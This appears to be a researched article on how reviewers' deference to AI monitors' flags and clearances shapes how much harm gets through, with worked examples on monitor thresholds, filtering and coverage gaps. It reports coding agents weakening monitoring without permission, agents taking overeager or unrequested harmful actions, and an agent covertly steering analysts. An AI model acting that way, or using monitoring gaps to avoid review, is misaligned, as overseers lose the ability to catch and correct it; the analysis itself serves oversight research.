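Platforms publish much more about appeals than about how moderators respond to flags. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users brought to this outside body between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, and it overturned 52% of removals.

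These figures don't show how often removals are wrong, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal half of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones, 53% of the appeals will be against wrong removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. The published rates also don't separate removals made by software alone from those a moderator confirmed, so they can't show whether moderators defer to flags.

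The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a standard format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). But an error rate calculated only from removals leaves out false clearances. The software's error rate also doesn't measure how often moderators confirm its flags.

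No published experiment seems to have had professional moderators judge the same posts with and without an AI's verdict and reported separate results for flags and clearances. A second pilot at Google comes closest. For two weeks, a language model highlighted the words behind its verdict in the posts that raters were judging. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of rule-breaking posts that the raters caught rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their "violation" decisions that were correct rose by 11 points.

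The rise in both measures suggests that the raters used the highlights with some judgment. If they had deferred to every highlighted phrase, they would probably have caught more violations but also marked more harmless posts as violations. But the raters had volunteered for the feature, and they judged different posts in the two periods. Thomas and colleagues also don't report how often a highlight changed a rater's mind, or what raters did when the model highlighted nothing.

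## How reviewers' deference changes the errors of an AI monitor

AI companies use AI systems called *monitors* to check what their other AIs do, and people review some of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal AI agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. At OpenAI, only 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' transcripts went on to further review.

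How much harm gets through depends on the monitor's errors, how much reviewers defer to its flags, and whether they see its clearances.

### Combining the two error rates

Suppose the monitor flags a share *h* of harmful actions and a share *f* of harmless ones. Reviewers *uphold* a flag when they agree with it and block the action. Four more numbers describe what the reviewers do.

| Monitor's verdict | Share of harmful actions that reviewers block | Share of harmless actions that reviewers block |
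|---|---|---|
| Flag | *u1* | *u0* |
| Clearance | *c1* | *c0* |

Reviewers stop some harmful actions by upholding correct flags, and others by catching what the monitor cleared. Adding the two gives the share of all harmful actions that they stop. Similarly, the share of harmless actions that they block needlessly is the sum of those blocked after a mistaken flag and those blocked after the monitor correctly cleared them.

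*final catch rate = h·u1 + (1 − h)·c1*

*final false-alarm rate = f·u0 + (1 − f)·c0*

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used a similar formula for cancers that radiologists miss when they use prompting software. They pointed out that better software can't reduce the share of missed cancers below the share that radiologists miss when the software is right. Likewise, if people review only flags, a monitor that flagged every harmful action would still stop only the share *u1* of them.

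### A million actions

In an invented example, AI agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms. Only 8.3% of the 10,890 flags are correct. The monitor clears everything else, including 100 harmful actions.

If people review only flags, *c1* and *c0* are zero. The table compares reviewers who usually accept a flag to those who often don't.

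| Reviewers | Correct flags upheld (*u1*) | False alarms upheld (*u0*) | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 98% | 60% | 882 | 5,994 |
| Sceptical | 80% | 10% | 720 | 999 |

The deferential reviewers stop 162 more harmful actions but block 4,995 more harmless ones. Their deference is worthwhile if letting a harmful action through is more than about 31 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Reviewers can stop at most 900 harmful actions because they never see the other 100.

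Real base rates may be higher than the 0.1% in this example. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of coding agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. If 1.9% of actions were harmful, 64% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. But a session contains many actions, so the rate per action is presumably lower.

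To illustrate the effect of lopsided deference, suppose reviewers see all million actions and the monitor's verdict on each. Without the verdicts, they would block 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, whether the monitor had flagged or cleared them. The table shows the results if reviewers accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise override.

| Reviewers defer to | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
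|---|---|---|
| Neither verdict | 800 | 19,980 |
| Flags only | 890 | 24,875 |
| Clearances only | 760 | 10,090 |
| Both | 850 | 14,985 |

Deferring to flags raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and deferring to clearances lowers both. Deferring more to one than the other therefore has much the same effect as changing the threshold for flagging. Deferring equally to both puts the result halfway between what the reviewers and the monitor would each have achieved alone.

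Whether deferring to clearances is the more dangerous habit depends on how much harm the actions could do. Here it lets through 40 more harmful actions but spares 9,890 harmless ones, or about 247 for each harmful action. That is a bad trade if a harmful action could cause a disaster, but it may be a good one for minor rule-breaking. The calculation assumes that reviewers defer as readily to wrong verdicts as to right ones, so reviewers who could tell them apart would do better.

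In practice, few organisations could review everything. At one minute per action, a million actions would take more than 16,000 hours.

### How a more sensitive monitor can stop less harm

Suppose the company lowers the monitor's threshold so that it flags 97% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. The monitor now misses 30 harmful actions instead of 100, but it produces 50,920 flags, of which 1.9% are correct.

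If reviewers upheld 90% of correct flags before the threshold changed, they stopped 810 harmful actions. If they uphold only 70% afterwards, they stop 679. The new threshold reduces harm only if reviewers uphold at least 84% of correct flags.

Reviewers might uphold fewer correct flags because of the cry-wolf effect or because they have less time for each flag, but the 20-point drop is only an assumption. Students in the gauge experiment followed nearly all the correct alarms despite many false ones. However, more than half of their alarms were correct, compared with one in 52 here.

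A lower threshold can also backfire when reviewers don't lose any trust. Suppose they still have time for only 10,890 flags and pick them at random. They would see about 207 harmful actions, and stop 187 of them if they upheld 90%. If they started with the highest-scored flags instead, they would avoid this loss but read roughly the same flags as before, so lowering the threshold would not help.

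Companies can have another AI filter the flags before people see them. The final catch rate is then *h·g·u1*, where *g* is the share of correct flags that the filter passes on. At Anthropic, about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. If even 1% of the flags were correct, 1,000 transcripts a week would deserve attention, and people would see at most 50 of them. A harmful transcript that the filter discards is in effect falsely cleared, even though the monitor flagged it.

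Outsiders can't calculate the final catch rate at these companies. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of simulated attacks that reach reviewers (*h·g*) and the share of those that reviewers escalate (*u1*).

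This monitoring also happens after the agent has acted. A correct decision by the reviewer may therefore reveal harm without preventing it.

### Strict thresholds leave the hardest errors

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but those that remain may be harder to recognise. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found this in face recognition. They asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs chosen with one of four commercial algorithms. Nine showed different people whom the algorithm would match at some threshold, and three showed the same person.

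The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of those in the most lenient group, where the threshold would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. They accepted 21% in the strictest group, where the threshold would wrongly match between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs. If a match is a flag, as in a watchlist search, *u0* therefore rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

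A strict threshold can still leave fewer errors overall. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 pairs would score in the lenient range and 9 in the strict one. At these rates, volunteers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. The real numbers would probably be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues generally chose the highest-scoring pairs in each range.

Volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches, so their review would have thrown out a third of them. This is an example of Gaube and colleagues' warning that human oversight can introduce errors. But the result may be too pessimistic. The researchers had picked the lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest range, and volunteers may have become inclined to answer "different" because most pairs showed different people.

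The volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict, so these figures measure how hard the errors are to spot, not deference. The volunteers might have accepted more false matches if they had seen the word "match". The share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms with similar accuracy. Two monitors with the same *h* and *f* could therefore produce different final error rates, even with the same reviewers.

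If AI monitors follow the same pattern, the extra false alarms from a lower threshold should be relatively easy to dismiss, so the larger queue would be less of a burden than its size suggests. But the extra harmful actions that the lower threshold catches may also look less suspicious, so reviewers may wrongly dismiss more of them.

### Checking what the monitor clears

In the example, checking a random 1% of clearances would take 9,891 reviews, almost as many as checking all the original flags would take. The sample would contain one harmful action on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

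Random checks are better for measuring a monitor's misses than for preventing harm, and even the measurement is rough. If reviewers found exactly one harmful action in the sample, the monitor could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 3 to 560 harmful actions, so its catch rate could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%.

Reviewers find more harmful actions when they check the highest-scored clearances. The lower threshold in the example added 40,030 flags, 70 of them correct. At the original threshold, those actions are the highest-scored clearances, and one in 572 is harmful. If reviewers spent their 9,891 checks on a random sample of them, they would see about 17 harmful actions instead of one. They would probably see more if they started with the highest scores.

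Checking these clearances differs from lowering the threshold because reviewers can handle them in a separate queue. Suppose the reviewers of the original flags keep upholding 90% of the correct ones, while another team checks all 40,030 extra actions and catches 70% of the harmful ones. Together they would stop 859 harmful actions, compared with 679 when everything arrived in one queue. The total number of reviews is the same, and the whole gain comes from assuming that false alarms in one queue don't make reviewers less careful with the other.

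*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a way to choose which scores people should check when an organisation can do only a limited number of reviews. The software alone handles the highest and lowest scores, as in content moderation. The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, so it leaves out deference.

Targeted checks also miss harmful actions that the monitor scored as very safe. In the example, 30 of the 100 false clearances fall below even the lower threshold. Only random checks can find those, so a company has reason to do both kinds.

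Some actions never receive a score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which had missed calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) and covered only activity in Claude Code. An unmonitored action goes through just like a cleared one. If the monitor in the example covered only 80% of harmful actions, the deferential reviewers would stop 706 harmful actions instead of 882. To reveal this gap, a sample check would have to include unmonitored actions as well as cleared ones.

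### Ordinary review of unflagged cases

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how much people can add by searching cases that an AI hasn't flagged. SNAP is a US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. Staff can double-check cases before paying, but don't have time to check them all.

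The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors that case documents could reveal, and 80% of its flags are right. It can't detect errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged. In an ordinary check, they spend ten minutes searching one part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

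Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above the 6% limit. The table shows how many of those 27 each kind of review could bring below the limit.

| Assumptions | Review of flags only | Review of flags, then of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
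| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

Even an AI that flagged every detectable error would get only 21 jurisdictions below the limit if people reviewed nothing else. Ordinary review helps because it can find kinds of errors that the AI can't. Ordinary review alone got 25 jurisdictions below the limit, but it typically cost about seven times as much as combining it with the AI's flags.

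Wrongly dismissing a flag harmed the combined approach slightly more than a missing flag did. In this design, reviewers don't search a flagged case any further, so any error they fail to correct remains, whereas they may still search a case in which the AI flagged nothing. Chohlas-Wood also tried letting reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, which brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, but usually at a higher cost.

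The simulation used real records of payment errors but no real AI or reviewers. It also assumed that reviewers search a case just as well after the AI has found nothing in it. Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for ordinary checks, but not lower ones. If reviewers were less careful after the AI found nothing, ordinary checks would add less than shown in the table.

### When reviewers miss what the monitor misses

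Reviewing clearances may catch fewer harmful actions than expected, even if reviewers don't defer to the AI, because people and AI can find the same cases difficult. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful actions in the example are obvious and 200 are subtle, and that reviewers working alone would catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall.

| Harmful actions | Monitor flags | Monitor clears | Cleared actions that reviewers would catch |
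|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious (800) | 780 | 20 | 19 |
| Subtle (200) | 120 | 80 | 16 |
| All (1,000) | 900 | 100 | 35 |

The reviewers would catch only 35% of the false clearances, because most of these errors are subtle. They are deciding exactly as they would without the monitor, so deference would not explain a shortfall from an expected 80%.

Deference to flags can be valuable here. Reviewers who trusted only their own judgment would dismiss 96 of the 120 correct flags on subtle actions. The monitor is most useful where reviewers can't see the problem themselves, but only if they are willing to defer to its flags.

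Strigini and colleagues gave a related, invented example in which 90% of cancers were easy to find and 10% were difficult. Cutting the software's misses among the easy cancers by a factor of ten reduced the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cancers reduced it to 17.1%. Readers in the example found most of the easy cancers whether or not the software had marked them, but they were much more likely to find a difficult one if the software had marked it.

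Even systems that different people build separately often fail on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting an AI, by having clinicians and the AI diagnose the same cases separately. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinicians are therefore wrong in 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 9% of those it gets right.

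Measuring the overlap in errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and an AI with independent errors would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

In breast screening, the errors of AI and radiologists seem to overlap, but only partly. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed at an earlier screening, although experts could see them in hindsight. The models detected 80% and 83% of these, compared with 87% and 90% of cancers that screening had found. Each model was thus about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer the radiologists had missed as one they had found, but it still detected most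 of those they had missed.

A company could add a second AI monitor instead of more human reviewers. This helps more when the two monitors make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People might notice some omissions that AI systems don't, but they also miss many. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors.

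AI systems' errors overlapped much more in a test of fake photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to pick out AI-generated photos of things like damaged goods, which someone might submit as evidence in a legal dispute. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. The correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Pairing one of these models with a person would therefore add more than pairing it with another model.

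Deference could remove much of that advantage. On images from the hardest generator, people caught 48.5% of the fakes, while the models caught an average of 5.9%. The participants did not see the models' verdicts. If they had, and had accepted half of the clearances they disagreed with, the formula for the final catch rate suggests they would have caught only about 26% of those fakes. They would also have wrongly rejected about 18% of real photos instead of 36%, because the models cleared every real photo.

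## Reviewing AI agents, and safeguards against lopsided deference

People who use AI agents often act as reviewers, because they can object to an agent's plan, its individual commands or its finished work. An agent's proposal is somewhat like a clearance, since it implies that the action is fine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

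Delegating more work to an AI agent can make mistakes harder to see. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Delegating may not have caused the invalid solutions, because people who know less may both delegate more and make more mistakes.

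### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the randomised trial in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study invented data about a farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions involved, each with two defensible options.

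| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Change over time against other farms |
| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Extend it |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and that the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

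On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have chosen some of those options anyway, but because a coin flip determined the agent's option, deference can be estimated without a group working alone. Analysts whom the agent didn't influence would have agreed with it 50% of the time, so inferred acceptance is (86 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 72%. This means that when the agent's option differed from what an analyst would otherwise have chosen, the analyst adopted it about 72% of the time.

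Many of these analysts may have had only a weak preference, or none. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points), which was not statistically significant. However, its positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a supervisor who checks only the recommendation may miss the decisions that led to it.

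The analysts seldom acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Organisations therefore can't measure deference reliably by asking reviewers how much they relied on the AI.

KIberblick describes several limits of the trial. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might not do so consistently. But without that instruction, the agent still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so many teams using the same agent could make the same choices.

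Following the agent also wasn't a mistake in this trial, because both options were defensible. The agent seems to have helped with the rest of the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Ending the programme is closest to a flag, and extending it is closest to a clearance. But as with the judges' risk scores, the 17-point effect doesn't show which of the two positions influenced people more.

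### Choosing between two candidate answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that have right answers, focusing on those where an AI was least confident. Before answering, 46 people recruited online saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

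The 61% overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, 22% of the answers that followed its suggestions were still correct, presumably because people had picked the second candidate. People therefore adopted a wrong suggestion in about 48% of cases. Some of them would have given the same wrong answer alone, so the 48% is not a rate of deference. The next table compares these results with those of people who answered the same questions without seeing the AI's answers.

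| AI's own answer | Questions | Correct without the AI's answers | Correct with the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the AI was right, its suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points, which implies an acceptance rate of about 31%. When it was wrong, accuracy did not fall, so on balance the suggestions seem to have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers. Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance because the help did little good on the questions where the AI most needed correcting.

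Some questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, so a "yes" was a flag and a "no" was a clearance. On six of these, all involving a deceptive assistant, most people were wrong without AI suggestions and right with them. Xu and colleagues infer that a flag can lead people to reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless.

Six questions are too few to show that flags have more influence. About two thirds of the transcripts in the full collection were deceptive, so six chosen at random would all be deceptive about 8% of the time. The question also had only two possible answers, so people presumably saw an argument for each. If so, the AI's verdict was whichever answer came first.

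### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code can show the user a permission request before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. The requests also appear for routine commands, so they aren't flags. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are presumably safe.

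Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands. But users can reject a safe plan because they want something different.

Anthropic tested reviewers more directly by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, in place of an ordinary permission request. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier that approves or blocks actions in auto mode caught 89% of the same commands.

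| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers hadn't seen the classifier's verdicts, so deference can't explain why they caught so few of its misses.

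The reviewers seem to have become less attentive over time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. They had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The published results don't include how many safe commands they rejected.

Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between the users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

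Anthropic's earlier account gives the classifier's errors at each of its two stages. The first stage checks every action that reaches the classifier, and the second examines the flagged actions more closely. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
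| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also dismisses some correct flags and can't catch anything the first stage missed. A person who reviews only flags can likewise dismiss correct ones and can't catch what was never flagged. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

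Neither account reports how often users overrule the classifier's blocks, which would be the most relevant figure for deference to flags. The analyst trial, the candidate-answer study and the permission figures do not directly compare flags with clearances.

Security analysts who check suspicious emails work with both kinds of verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that a Microsoft agent improved the accuracy of analysts' verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. Analysts using the agent also found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute. The agent's ordering of the emails and its explanations both contributed. But an overall gain in accuracy can't show whether analysts deferred more when the agent called an email dangerous or when it called one safe.

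### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Reviewers who judge an item before seeing the AI's verdict can't stop looking early because the AI cleared it. This should protect mainly against false clearances and less against false alarms, because the reviewer still sees the flag afterwards and may give in to it. Forming an opinion first is only a partial defence, as the analysts who switched sides show.

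A trial with 48 physicians, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from physicians making their own judgment first. They classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that the researchers made steadily less reliable. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), the AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and was always wrong in the last block. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

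In the last block, physicians who had to form their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support having physicians judge first. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which could have confused physicians even if they ignored the AI.

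Only 12.5% of physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked. Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

Judging first may work better in tasks that involve a search. In the mammogram experiment that compared immediate with delayed prompts, people who searched on their own before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers. A short heart recording leaves less to search, so a clearance is less likely to end the search early. The heart-sound researchers call for tests on other tasks, such as classifying images. They add that judging first takes longer but might help physicians keep their skills.

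Hiding the AI's verdicts until reviewers have decided can't work in a queue that contains only flagged items, because an item's presence in the queue reveals the verdict. An organisation would have to mix in some cleared items, which would also let it measure how well its reviewers do without the AI.

According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option. Presenting several options has a weakness, because people in the candidate-answer study tended to favour the AI's first suggestion over its second, even when the second was right. Randomising the order could at least keep this tendency from consistently favouring the AI's preferred answer.

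### Planted test items

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them. The screeners learn afterwards that the threat was not real. Organisations could test reviewers of AI in a similar way, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Neely argues that executives should not count human oversight as a safeguard until they have planted known errors and measured how many of them the reviewers catch.

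A planted harmful item that the AI has cleared tests whether reviewers catch false clearances, and a planted harmless item that it has flagged tests whether they dismiss false alarms. Planting only harmful items would reward reviewers for rejecting too much. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%.

To measure deference, the organisation should also show the same planted items to other reviewers without any verdict, as a baseline. Even a plain comparison of catch rates would need about 290 planted items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%.

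Planted items could also improve reviewers' attention by making harmful items less rare, and feedback on them would let reviewers learn about false clearances as well as false alarms. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted items, or become too suspicious of genuine items. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the planted command never ran anything harmful.

### Equal effort for both kinds of override

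If reviewers have to explain only one kind of override, they may make it less often, so an organisation could ask for the same explanation whether they override a flag or a clearance. This protects against excess deference in either direction only to the extent that reviewers defer to avoid effort.

Even with equal explanations, overriding a clearance may take more work than overriding a flag, because blocking an item may start an investigation while passing it may take one click. The organisation could even this out by having someone other than the reviewer carry out the investigation.

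Unequal effort can also be a sensible choice. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service, so that users can't hastily approve them. Permission requests have the opposite imbalance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, in effect clearing those commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad.

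### Letting the AI say it is unsure

An AI that must flag or clear every item gives a verdict even when it has little basis for one. It could use a third verdict, "unsure", to tell reviewers to rely on their own judgment. Marking items near the flagging threshold "unsure" would replace some false clearances just below it and some false alarms just above it. In the example with a million actions, marking the 40,030 highest-scored clearances "unsure" would replace 70 of the 100 false clearances.

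Uncertain items need an explicit label. If the AI leaves them unlabeled, reviewers may treat them as cleared, as people did with headlines that carried no warning.

An "unsure" verdict also helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 81% of the time. On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. An "unsure" label based on the transcript scores would have marked right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate.

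Reviewers may also treat the remaining verdicts differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group sometimes received none, and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so the advice was equally good in both groups.

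When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater acceptance to a lighter mental burden, since experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. Experts who always received advice accepted less of it over time, and abstention reduced that decline.

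For a monitor, this could mean that letting it answer "unsure" makes confident reviewers defer more to its remaining flags and clearances. That would be useful if those verdicts had become more accurate, but harmful otherwise. The finance experiment didn't test whether the effect differs between warnings and reassurance.

### Reporting each kind of override separately

A combined override rate can hide large differences between types of request, as Anthropic's figures show. Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 50 commands for every plan it presents. At the published approval rates, users would approve about 96% of all requests while rejecting more than a third of the plans.

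Organisations should therefore report overrides of flags and overrides of clearances separately, and split each by whether the AI's verdict was correct. Planted items make this possible because the organisation already knows the right answer. Separate figures don't prevent deference by themselves, but they show which direction needs attention. A company whose reviewers correct 80% of planted false alarms and 20% of planted false clearances would gain little from making flags easier to dismiss.

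The heart-sound researchers suggest that hospitals and AI developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many decisions at once. They recommend sharing accountability with these organisations.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in medicine, hiring and biometric identification. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't distinguish between relying too much on flags and relying too much on clearances.

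Reviewers may find it hard to notice an AI's influence, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent that had influenced them. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured procedures for overriding an AI. It also warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians accept an AI's conclusion when it matches their own and dismiss it when it doesn't. Training staff only to distrust the AI could make them more likely to dismiss it when they disagree with it.

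Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The current dates depend on the outcome of that proposal.

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport check, where a match clears the person.

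In a watchlist search, the rule protects people against false alarms. Volunteers in the face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches that had passed the strictest threshold. If two such people judged independently, both would accept only about 4%. But the volunteers recognised only 67% of true matches, so two of them would both confirm about 45%. Trained staff would probably do better, and two people would tend to struggle with the same faces, so a second check would screen out fewer false matches and lose fewer true ones than this calculation implies. The rule doesn't require anyone to check the faces that the system failed to match.
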